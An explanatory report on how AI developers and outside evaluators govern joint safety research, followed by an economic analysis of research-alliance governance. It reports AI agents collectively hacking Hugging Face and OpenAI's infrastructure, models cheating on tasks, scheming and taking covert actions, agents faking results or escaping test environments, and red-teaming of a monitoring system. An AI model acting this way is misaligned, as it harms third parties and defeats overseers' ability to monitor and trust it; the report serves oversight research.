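# Governing joint safety research between AI developers and outside partners

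## What is joint safety research, and what has to be governed?

Joint safety research is work that an AI developer and an outside organisation do together to find out whether the developer's models could cause serious harm, and whether its precautions would prevent it. The developers are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Their outside partners test models, attack safeguards, read internal documents and publish part of what they find. This work has no agreed standard yet, so developers mostly choose their own partners and negotiate terms with each one. Governance here means those terms and how they are enforced.

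### Why developers and outside partners need each other

Anyone can pay to use a released model, but most of the evidence about its safety stays inside the company. The developer has the unreleased versions, the training data and the monitoring logs, and its staff know why they made particular choices. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it offered them model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

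Some questions cannot be answered without such material. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) faced this limit when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR somewhat because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or it might have learned to evade the monitors. METR (2026) wrote that testing before release cannot determine which is true, because the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

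Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic makes a similar point by comparison with banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any observer, so regulators post examiners inside it. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and one clear difference is that a bank does not choose its examiner.

The partner brings expertise and distance from the developer's interests. OpenAI, for instance, supplements its own benchmarks with outside ones, including a virology test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A developer could hire experts itself, but it profits from the model it is judging, and its staff may talk themselves into a comfortable conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in outsiders.

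Outside partners can be more or less independent of developers. METR gets most of its funding from donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it makes heavy use of free access to those companies' models.

Sometimes the developer has better tools than the outside partner. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to test how dangerous a malicious user could make it by doing the same. Few organisations outside the large developers can run that experiment. OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise the method, and their comments changed the final procedure.

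### Five kinds of work

Testing before release is the most familiar kind of joint safety research. The developer gives a partner early access to a model, and the partner runs its own tests of what the model can do. For example, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Counting solutions reached by cheating as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust.

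Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. The target can be the model itself or the defences around it. An entry for October 2026 in METR's *Updates* describes how one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A successful red team ends up with a list of working attacks, which is itself worth keeping secret.

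A partner can also review the developer's own risk report. In the report, the developer argues that the danger from a model is low, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports that argument. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, using an unredacted copy. Reviewers depend on the developer for much of what they know. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) worked from Anthropic's drafts and then obtained more nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result.

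One kind of joint safety research investigates incidents that have already happened. In July 2026 roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done and why, as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes. To get through some 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and they listed this among the limitations of their findings. Such investigations may become common. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

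In joint research, a developer and an outside partner try to learn something new about models in general. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, built tests for "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a training method the two organisations tried cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%.

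Real projects mix these kinds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combines METR's own tests, information from the participating developers and the results of a red-teaming exercise to assess whole companies. This complicates the agreement, because terms that suit a research project may not suit an assessment of the company that supplied the data.

### Who the partners are

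Nonprofits such as METR, Redwood and SecureBio do much of the published work, but commercial firms do it too. Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI is working with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

Governments have set up testing bodies, and OpenAI works with two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A rival developer can also be a partner. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, which OpenAI described as the first exercise of its kind.

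University researchers have often worked without any agreement, using the same public products as everyone else. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers argued in an open letter that the companies' rules against misuse were also deterring honest testing, because researchers who probed a model too hard risked a banned account or a lawsuit. They asked for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish responsible testing, as ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reported.

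### What an agreement has to settle

Before the developer shares anything, the partner normally signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which it promises to keep confidential information secret and to use it only for an agreed purpose. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes unreleased models, everything those models produce, the partner's own work product and the terms of the contract. A partner who signs such a clause promises to keep its own findings secret until OpenAI approves their publication in writing. One excerpt makes an exception for academic work on versions that OpenAI has already released to the public.

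Secrecy is only one of the subjects on which the two sides need an answer before work begins:

- Scope: which models, dates and questions the work covers. For the Hugging Face investigation OpenAI set a window from 26 June to 13 July 2026, and the investigators answered seven questions. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure fell outside it.
- Access: which versions of a model the partner may use, which records it may read and which employees it may question.
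- Time: how long the partner has, and whether it can come back. The Hugging Face team planned to spend two days at OpenAI and needed six, over three visits. Apollo's current assessment gives a team of six people four months, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Confidentiality: who may know what, within the partner's organisation as well as outside it. METR gives every unreleased model an animal codename. It also warns staff against confirming that they do not have access to a model, since even that tells the listener something, as METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains.
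- Security: how the partner guards its computers and accounts against theft. The risk is real. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in one of which attackers stole a key to public models, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.
- Payment: who bears the cost. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation.
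- Publication: who reads a report before it appears, and what that reader may remove. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.
- Disputes: what happens when the two sides disagree. METR may object in public to one of Anthropic's redactions, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something that an employee said.
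- Ending the work: how the project stops, and which duties continue afterwards. Under one of OpenAI's excerpts the duty of secrecy lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the partner must keep for as long as they remain trade secrets.

Generous terms on one subject can be of little use if the terms on another are strict. The right to publish does not help a partner if the research scope left out the important question, and wide access helps the public only if the partner may describe what it saw.

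### What each side fears

Developers worry most that an outside evaluator will carry secrets to a competitor. Evaluators often work with several companies, and knowing how one company trains its models would be valuable to the others. Measures discussed in talks in autumn 2026 included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone stationed at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

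Developers also worry about errors in reports, which is reasonable because an outsider with a few weeks of partial access can easily misread what it finds. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate, and OpenAI checks publications for factual accuracy. But a company that can correct mistakes before publication may also be able to soften criticism, and readers of the final report cannot tell which it did.

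Partners fear that they will not see the most important evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that assessors in OpenAI's November programme cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

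Employees also worry about talking to outside partners. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, OpenAI employees now have a reason to be guarded with outside partners.

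Another concern is that developers could censor their partners' findings. METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on nonpublic information, but said OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone.

A developer can also influence a report without removing a word, because the partner will want to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's researchers gave better evidence in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. They wrote that they depend on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that these considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their conclusions. Their admission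 is easy to believe because evaluators gain nothing by making it, and the pressure they describe can exist without any threat from the developer.

### An informal beginning

Joint safety research began with very little governance. In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted that METR seemed to have had no special access since those tests, and said that many people in AI safety were wrong to assume it had a standing role at the large developers.

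METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. An NDA covered all of the work, and METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence the decision to release. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems than the ones they had tried.

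By late 2026 some partners had far stronger terms, especially embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Yet METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard NDA and warned readers, for the second time, not to mistake the result for formal oversight. In the same note it called the evaluation an excellent step forward and welcomed the chance to try such arrangements "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship". METR therefore sees a drawback in formalising this work, even though it tells the public not to rely on the informal version as oversight. How much governance does joint safety research need, and at what point do the controls do more harm than the leaks, gaps and suppressed findings they prevent?

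## Why can both too little and too much governance harm a research partnership?

Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1930s, mostly by looking at manufacturers. They argue that controls on a partnership prevent some losses and cause others. If the agreement is loose, one partner can take the other's knowledge or do less than its share, but if it is strict, both lose time to approvals and committees. Which loss is larger depends on the work, so the same terms can be too loose for one project and too strict for another. Economists call this approach transaction cost economics because it compares ways of organising work by the time, effort and money people spend reaching agreements, checking on each other and settling disputes.

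### Contracts with gaps

The theory began with a puzzle about companies. Textbooks in the 1930s described an economy in which prices direct workers and materials to their most valuable use, yet a worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager told him to. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) attributed this to the cost of using markets. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. One long contract would avoid some of that work, but the further ahead it runs, the less buyers know about what they will need. The parties therefore agree on the limits of what the supplier may have to do and leave the details for later.

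Coase then had to explain why one giant company does not produce everything. He answered that management has costs too, and that they rise as a company grows and its managers make worse use of people and materials. A company should expand until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market.

Oliver Williamson turned this idea into a theory that economists could test. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), starts from two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, which means that people try to act sensibly but cannot foresee everything, so every complex contract is incomplete. The second is opportunism, which means that some people will exploit the gaps. The theory needs both assumptions. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transaction Cost Theory* that people with perfect foresight could write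 a contract for every possible event, and perfectly honest people could leave the contract blank and agree to "work things out".

The assumption of opportunism has drawn more criticism. Some management scholars say it encourages managers to expect the worst of their partners, or to cheat first. Hennart, Silverman and colleagues reply that the assumption requires only that a few people act opportunistically some of the time, and that nobody can tell in advance who they will be. They also see promise in a milder assumption, bounded reliability, which Verbeke and Greidanus proposed in 2009. It holds that people usually make promises in good faith, then take on too much or change their priorities. A company that moves its best scientist to a more urgent project does as much damage to a partnership as one that never meant to send her. But the remedy may differ, because a penalty that deters cheating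 works less well on a partner that has promised too much.

Williamson predicted that people would match the form of an agreement to the hazards of the exchange. Where either side can easily find another partner, a simple market contract is enough. Where the two sides depend on each other and conditions may change, they do better under closer control. Sceptics had complained that anyone can find some transaction cost to explain any arrangement after the fact. Williamson accepted this and held that the theory must predict which form of organisation people will choose, counting only costs that differ between the available forms. By 2006 researchers had published more than 800 tests, and Williamson reported that they broadly supported the theory.

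### Why research is harder to govern

Williamson's best-known hazard concerns investments that lose value outside one relationship. For example, once a supplier has paid to build a machine for a single customer, that customer can press for a lower price. Economists call this problem "hold-up". Oxley (1997), in *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances*, noted that hold-up is only one of a wider class of contractual hazards and applied Williamson's theory to another, the loss of knowledge to a partner.

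In a research alliance, independent organisations agree to do research together. The main thing at stake is knowledge, which makes three ordinary contracting problems worse.

Research contracts have larger gaps than other contracts because the partners do not know what they will find. Sampson's *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (2004) contrasts an alliance that customises software for industrial customers with one that develops the next generation of integrated circuits. Lawyers can describe most of what the software alliance should deliver, but any description of the new circuits is partly a guess. The same uncertainty affects schedules. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI took three times as long as planned.

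Effort is also hard to observe. A customer can count the parts a factory delivers, but a research team that finds nothing may have been lazy or unlucky. Each partner also shares in the results regardless of how much it contributes, so it has a reason to contribute less. Economists call this free riding. In *The Role of Lawyers in Strategic Alliances* (2003), Sampson gives the example of a firm that saves money by assigning less experienced scientists.

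A firm may also leak valuable know-how simply by letting a partner visit its site, and it cannot take that knowledge back. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, write that a partner can pick up hints about a firm's strategy or about which ideas work, figures for comparing performance, the names of key staff it might hire, written designs and procedures, and unwritten skills. They consider leaks of the hints, figures and names close to unavoidable in any joint research.

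Preventing free riding can make leakage worse. To judge a partner's effort, a firm has to look closely at the partner's work, and knowledge leaks through close contact. Fear of leakage also harms the partnership, even if nothing leaks. A worried firm may keep its best technology and people out of the project without breaking the contract, and Sampson adds that a partner who sees free riding may start to do the same.

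The main opportunism hazards in research (risks that a partner will exploit gaps in the agreement) are free riding and leakage. Too little governance leaves them uncontrolled.

### Two ways to run a research alliance

Oxley placed types of alliance on a line between the open market and the single company. Sampson compares two of them, the pooling contract and the equity joint venture. In a pooling contract, the partners combine their abilities without creating a new organisation. In an equity joint venture, they set up a jointly owned company to run the work.

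| | Pooling contract | Equity joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Each partner decides most things for itself | Partners decide by consensus |
| Daily management | The partner firms | The venture's own managers |
| Ownership of assets | The partner firms | The partner firms and the venture |
| Setup cost | Low | High |
| Adapts best to | Changes that one partner can handle alone | Changes that require the partners to act together |

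The agreement between the chipmaker Ramtron and Fujitsu to develop ferroelectric technologies together is a pooling contract. It made each company responsible for managing the work at its own site. An engineer at either site could change an experiment without waiting for the other company. The arrangement is weak when a change at one site requires a change at the other, because nobody is in charge of both.

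SICPA Industries and Flex Products chose a joint venture, in which a committee with equal numbers from each firm assigned the tasks. Neither firm had to do anything that the committee had not approved unanimously. This rule protected each firm from work that served only the other, but it also let one doubtful member block a good idea.

Besides giving each side a veto, a joint venture can limit a partner's ability to move a scientist to a more urgent project. In a venture between Read-Rite and Sumitomo Metal Industries that made parts for disk drives, staff sent by Sumitomo became employees of the venture. Sumitomo could not call them back unless both the venture's president and the employee agreed. Oxley and Sampson, drawing on Gary Pisano's 1989 study of biotechnology, explain that partners who share ownership also have more closely aligned interests and must disclose more to each other,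 which makes monitoring easier.

### Where bureaucratic costs come from

A joint venture costs far more to negotiate and set up than a pooling contract, but the larger losses may come later, from bureaucracy. Sampson describes three: joint decisions take longer, controls on employees weaken their incentive to pursue unusual ideas, and the choice of which projects to continue becomes political, so it may reflect the wishes of a few people rather than the interests of the partners. These losses are hard to see in a budget because nobody records the experiments that researchers decide not to propose.

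Partners probably can't avoid these costs by setting up strong controls and using them only when necessary. Williamson considered this idea for a company that buys its supplier. Suppose the new owner promises to intervene only when doing so would bring a net gain. If it kept that promise, the combined company would never do worse than the two separate ones, and more control would always be better.

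The plan depends on four promises. The owner must let the supplier's division keep its earnings, intervene only when that helps, and honestly report and share the gains. The supplier's managers must take good care of equipment that no longer belongs to them. These promises are hard to enforce. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, while neglect of equipment is discovered late and is hard to prove. People in the larger organisation also have more to gain from internal politics.

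A joint committee faces a difficulty similar to the one Williamson described in acquisitions. Its members cannot credibly promise to use their veto only for the good of the project. Researchers who know about the veto will plan around it, so a control can change how people work even if it is never used.

### The threshold

If both forms of governance have drawbacks, the best choice depends on how serious the hazards are. Sampson draws this trade-off as two curves that cross. Straight lines simplify her figure but make the reasoning easy to follow.

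Let h stand for the level of opportunism hazard in a project. Light governance, such as a pooling contract, costs a + bh: a fixed amount a, plus a loss b for every unit of hazard. Heavy governance, such as a joint venture, costs A + Bh. Its fixed cost is higher (A > a) because of the board, the negotiations and the slower decisions. Its loss per unit of hazard is lower (B < b) because the controls prevent some leakage and free riding. The two cost the same when

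a + bh = A + Bh,

which gives the threshold

h* = (A − a) / (b − B).

The threshold, h*, is the extra fixed cost of heavy governance divided by the amount it saves per unit of hazard. Light governance costs less when the hazard is below h*, and heavy governance costs less when the hazard is above it.

Take some invented numbers. If light governance costs 10 + 6h and heavy governance costs 40 + 2h, then h* = 30/4 = 7.5.

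| Hazard level | Light governance | Heavy governance | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 46 | 18 (over-governance) |
| 7.5 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 10 (under-governance) |

Near the threshold, the choice of governance hardly matters. Further away, each unit of distance adds 4 to the loss from choosing too much or too little. Over-governance looks worse in the table only because its example, at 3, is further from the threshold of 7.5 than the under-governance example, at 10. We can't use the model to determine which mistake does more harm in practice, though over-governance did in Sampson's data.

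Partners in a hurry should tolerate more hazard before they accept heavy controls. Suppose a rival is about to launch a competing product, and the delays of a joint venture raise its fixed cost from 40 to 50. The hazard threshold for choosing the joint venture then rises from 7.5 to 10. Sampson likewise argues that when speed matters, a pooling contract remains the better choice at higher levels of hazard.

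The model assumes, as Sampson does explicitly, that bureaucratic costs do not depend on the hazard. In the example, they are part of the fixed 40, while the 2h is damage that the controls fail to prevent. This assumption is open to doubt, because adding partners makes both leaks harder to control and a unanimous vote harder to get. If each unit of hazard added 1 to the bureaucratic cost of a joint venture, the threshold would rise from 7.5 to 10. If each unit added 4, the lines would never cross, and light governance would have the lower total cost at every level of hazard.

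The partners can also reduce the hazard by doing less together. Oxley and Sampson argue that direct competitors often need to, because even a joint venture may not protect them enough. They can keep manufacturing and marketing out of the alliance, or divide the research into parts that each firm completes alone. In the example, cutting the hazard from 10 to 5 would reduce the lowest available cost from 60 to 40. The partners gain from this if the work they give up is worth less than 20.

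### What makes an alliance hazardous

Nobody can measure h directly. Researchers instead look at which alliances firms choose to run as joint ventures and treat that choice as a sign that a contract alone seemed too risky. This assumes that firms mostly recognise hazards when they see them, even if some choose badly. In telecommunications equipment, Sampson found that several features made a joint venture more likely:

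- More than two partners. Each firm has more people to watch and more places from which its knowledge can escape.
- Work beyond research, such as joint manufacturing, marketing or supply. Pisano and Oxley had found the same pattern in their own studies.
- Broad research aims, meaning an attempt to develop next-generation technology.
- Weak courts or weak rule of law in a partner's home country. A contract offers less protection if no court will enforce it promptly. Strong patent protection seemed to reduce the need for joint ventures, but the effect disappeared once Sampson accounted for the legal system as a whole.
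- Cultural distance between the partners' home countries.

Contrary to the theory, firms also chose joint ventures more often for narrow projects, which should be the easiest to put in a contract. Sampson suggests that the narrow alliances may have been complex in other ways, since 51% of them crossed national borders, compared with 38% of the broad ones. This is plausible, but sceptics of the theory complained about this kind of after-the-fact explanation.

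### Why firms choose the wrong form

Firms have good reason to avoid mismatched governance if it is expensive, but Sampson thinks many do not give the matter enough attention. Senior executives often propose an alliance, agree on what each company will bring and leave the other details open. Some are overconfident about what they can manage through contracts. Others rely on rules of thumb, or cannot assess all the hazards before the work begins.

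Competition should eventually correct these mistakes, but firms can learn only from alliances whose results they can see. Unlike pharmaceutical firms, telecommunications firms in the early 1990s had no dominant model to copy, and Sampson suggests they were still finding out what worked.

Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been sensible decisions. A firm that was losing customers might knowingly have accepted a risk of leaks to finish sooner. A researcher who saw only the contract and the number of partners would have counted that as a mistake.

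## What did studies of research alliances find?

Economists had mostly tested which form of governance firms choose, and knew much less about whether firms do better when they choose as the theory predicts. Bleeke and Ernst found in 1993 that more than 40% of alliances fell short of the partners' expectations, though possibly for reasons unrelated to governance.

Sampson tried to estimate how many patents firms lost by choosing the wrong form of alliance. By her estimates, firms that used a joint venture for a low-hazard project lost about three quarters of the patents they could have expected, while firms that relied on a contract for a high-hazard project lost almost none. The calculation behind these estimates is fragile, and later work supports only part of the strong case they appear to make for light governance.

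### How Sampson estimated the cost

The sample consists of 464 research alliances that telecommunications equipment firms began between 1991 and 1993. Pooling contracts made up 399 of these, and equity joint ventures the other 65. The alliances involved 487 firms from 34 countries.

Joint ventures might produce few patents because firms save them for difficult projects, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. Sampson used two models to deal with this problem, which statisticians call self-selection.

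Her first model uses the features that made joint ventures more common, such as extra partners and weak courts, to estimate how likely the partners in a given alliance were to choose one. That probability is her measure of hazard. She counts a joint venture as over-governance if the probability was low, and a contract as under-governance if it was very high. Combining a dozen features into one number lets her compare alliances that differ in many ways at once.

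The second model estimates how many patents a firm applied for in the four years after the alliance began. Because patents vary greatly in value, Sampson gave more weight to those that later patents cited often. She estimated one equation for firms in contracts and another for firms in joint ventures. Both account for the firm's earlier patents, its partners' patents, how much the partners' technologies overlap and several features of the alliance. They also correct for hidden differences between firms that choose contracts and firms that choose joint ventures. A firm appears in the data once for each alliance it joined, which gives 817 observations for contracts and 188 for joint ventures.

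To estimate how many patents a firm loses by choosing the wrong form, Sampson took a typical firm that had done so, with the median value of every feature. She used one equation to predict its patents under the form it had chosen and the other to predict them under the form it should have chosen. The results are therefore predictions for typical firms, not counts of patents that real firms obtained.

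### A large loss and a tiny one

Sampson separated low hazards from high ones in two ways. Her preferred rule leaves out the alliances in the middle, where she was most likely to put one in the wrong group. These are her predictions under that rule, in citation-weighted patents over four years:

| | Low hazard | High hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling contract | 107 | 109 |
| Equity joint venture | 26 | 113 |
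| Loss from the wrong choice | 81 | 4 |

In a low-hazard project, an unnecessary joint venture cuts the firm's patents from 107 to 26, a loss of 76%. In a high-hazard project, using a contract instead of a joint venture cuts them from 113 to 109, a loss of about 4%. Her other rule, which keeps every alliance and splits them at the 50% mark, gives losses of 70% and 10%, so the pattern does not depend on leaving out the alliances in the middle.

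Three of the four predictions are almost the same. Firms in contracts did about as well in hazardous projects as in safe ones, and firms in hazardous joint ventures did only slightly better. The whole case against over-governance comes from the fourth prediction, the 26 for joint ventures in safe projects.

Sampson also gives an overall figure, which is easy to misread. She reports that matched governance yields 220 patents and mismatched governance 135, an improvement of 62%, and describes these as results for the median firm. But 220 is the sum of the two correct choices (107 and 113), and 135 is the sum of the two wrong ones (26 and 109). These sums give both mistakes equal weight, however often firms made each, and hide the fact that over-governance accounts for 81 of the 85 missing patents. Her conclusion then describes mismatched governance as carrying a penalty of 61%, the figure from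 her other rule. That is the gain from correcting a mistake, whereas the loss from making one, measured against matched governance, is 38%.

The introduction to the same paper puts the average improvement at 138%. Sampson does not explain the number, but it matches the mean of the four percentage gains in her detailed results:

(307 + 4 + 231 + 12) / 4 = 138.5

The first two percentages come from her preferred rule and the last two from the 50% split, so the average counts many of the same alliances twice. It also exaggerates the effect of over-governance, because percentage gains are larger when the starting number is small. An increase from 26 patents to 107 is a 307% gain, but the reverse is a 76% loss. The 138% is therefore not a useful summary, and the four predictions in the table represent her findings better.

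### Can one joint venture do that much damage?

The patent counts in the table include all of a firm's patents, even those from laboratories that had no part in the alliance. Sampson considered counting only patents that seemed related to the alliance, but decided that sorting them would be too subjective. Instead, she used the firm's earlier patents and other controls to separate the alliance's effect from everything else.

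Taken literally, her result means that one unnecessary joint venture reduced a typical firm's total patent output by three quarters. That could happen to a small firm that put most of its researchers into the venture. In a larger company, a slow committee might ruin the joint project, but it seems unlikely to ruin the work of every other laboratory. The sample contains both kinds of firm. The median firm observation had 13 weighted patents after the alliance, the mean was 462 and the largest had 6,420.

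About 31% of the firms in Sampson's study had more than one alliance, and at least one had 62, so the same patents can count as the outcome of both a contract and a joint venture. Sampson adjusted her standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, for repeated observations of the same firms. However, this adjustment cannot identify which alliance produced which patents.

A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that the firms with unnecessary joint ventures differed in some way not recorded in the data. Sampson's correction for self-selection is meant to deal with this, but it may have carried the difference into her predictions. The correction is an index that rises as the first model's predicted probability of a joint venture falls. In the joint venture equation, the index's coefficient implies that a venture with a predicted probability of 25% would yield 77% fewer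 patents than an otherwise identical venture with a probability of 65%. The gap between her two joint venture predictions, 26 and 113, is also 77%.

Her prediction formula uses all the variables in the equation, which suggests that she left the index in. If she did, the 26 reflects both any harm from bureaucracy and the unobserved problems of firms that made a surprising choice. For example, a firm might have insisted on a joint venture because it distrusted its partner, then obtained few patents because the distrust was justified.

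### How uncertain are the predictions?

Sampson gives no margin of error for any number in the table, but the standard errors in her equations offer a rough guide. On the equations' logarithmic scale, the high-hazard gap between 109 and 113 is about 0.04. In the joint venture equation, the standard errors for features such as having more than two partners are between 0.4 and 0.6. By comparison, the gap is too small to be evidence that joint ventures helped, even in the projects that seemed to need them most.

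The gap between 107 and 26 is much larger, about 1.4 on the same scale, but it depends on very few cases, because only some of the 65 joint ventures were low-hazard. Three years later, Sampson's *R&D Alliances and Firm Performance* (2007) analysed almost the same sample and estimated the effect of the joint venture form across all levels of hazard at 0.22, with a standard error of 0.91. By the usual 95% standard, joint ventures could have produced anywhere from a fifth as many patents as contracts to seven times as many. Sampson also warned that her estimates "differ dramatically" depending on whether she corrected for self-selection, which is a good reason to be careful with any single number from these data.

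The sorting into low and high hazards is uncertain too. The first model predicted the partners' choice correctly in 86% of cases, but guessing "contract" every time would have done equally well, because 86% of the alliances were contracts. Several of the model's features clearly shift the odds, but it is poor at identifying the individual alliances that became joint ventures, which Sampson must do to say who made a mistake.

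Even the dividing line is unclear. She describes her preferred rule as comparing the "top and bottom 40%", which could mean the 40% of alliances with the highest hazards and the 40% with the lowest. Her examples point to a different rule, based on the probability itself: an alliance with a probability of 35% is low-hazard and one with 65% is high-hazard. Each reading causes trouble:

- If she ranked the alliances, the high-hazard group contained about 186 of them. Since only 65 of the 464 alliances were joint ventures, a group that large must reach down to probabilities of roughly 35% or less. Sampson would then be calling a contract a mistake in alliances where her own model expected one.
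- If she used the probability itself, the high-hazard group was probably small, because few alliances can have had a probability above 60% when the average was about 14%. The median of a small group can easily be unrepresentative.

She does not report how many alliances fell into each group, which would have settled the matter.

### What four years can miss

Counting patents over a four-year window favours projects that produce them quickly. Sampson acknowledges that firms may use joint ventures for longer projects, whose patents would arrive after she stopped counting. One of her results fits this explanation. In joint ventures, attempts to develop next-generation technology were associated with about 68% fewer patents than moderately ambitious projects, but there was no significant difference under contracts. If those ventures were slow rather than unproductive, she has overstated the harm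 done by bureaucracy.

Her patent data also ended in 1997, so patents from the last years had little time to collect citations. This probably matters less, since it affected both forms and she controlled for the year each alliance began.

Alliances can also change after they start, but the database describes them only at the beginning. *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* reports that partners are more likely to alter their contracts after a change in strategy and when the original agreement contains fewer deterrents. Some contracts that Sampson classed as too light may therefore have become heavier within the four years. She would then understate the harm of under-governance, because she would be attributing the benefits of later amendments to the original contract.

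### Why hazardous contracts did so well

Safe and hazardous contracts differed by only two patents, which is almost as surprising as the damage from joint ventures. If leaks and free riding are serious problems, the hazardous contracts should have done noticeably worse. Sampson offers several explanations besides the possibility that some firms accepted a risk of leaks to finish sooner.

One possible explanation is that bureaucracy does unusual harm to research. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1994 that independent units will often do the research when it depends more on ideas than on capital, as in software and biotechnology. Sampson infers that joint control should harm research most, development less, and manufacturing or supply least. If so, her finding would apply only to creative work. She could not test this by comparing different kinds of alliances, because all the ones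 she studied involved research.

She also suggests that partners protect themselves in ways the contract does not mention, such as giving each firm its own stage of the project. If this is common, the 109 reflects hazards that the partners had already reduced. A firm that copied the light contract without the careful division of work might do much worse, so the result does not show that partners can ignore hazards.

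Oxley and Sampson studied a related precaution, leaving some activities out of the alliance. They examined 208 research alliances begun in 1996 that involved electronics or telecommunications equipment firms. People who work together on research, manufacturing and marketing usually bring a product to market faster. Yet 63% of the alliances covered only research, and Oxley and Sampson wanted to know whether fear of leaks was the reason.

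Rivals did seem to keep more of their work separate. Partners came from the same industry in 15% of the research-only alliances, but in none of the 37 that added marketing without manufacturing. Partners with headquarters in the same country, who are more likely to compete for the same customers, were also less likely to go beyond research. Firms behind the leaders in their industry were more willing to combine research, manufacturing and marketing when they formed alliances, perhaps because they had less to lose from leaks and more to gain from catching up.

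Partners appeared to take on joint manufacturing when their technologies overlapped enough for them to work together, and then often used a joint venture to control the risks. A joint venture did not seem to reassure them about joint marketing, and competitors avoided it.

This evidence about what firms do is useful but limited. Only 28 of the 208 alliances included partners from the same industry. These partners' general tendency to narrow their work was statistically weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Oxley and Sampson also did not measure how the alliances turned out, so their results show that some competitors gave up joint work, but not whether they were right to do so.

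### Fear of leaks or fear of the law?

Partners from the same industry chose contracts over joint ventures more often than other partners did, even after Oxley and Sampson accounted for the scope of the work. This goes against the theory, because competitors have the most to fear from leaks and so should have wanted the stronger protection of a joint venture.

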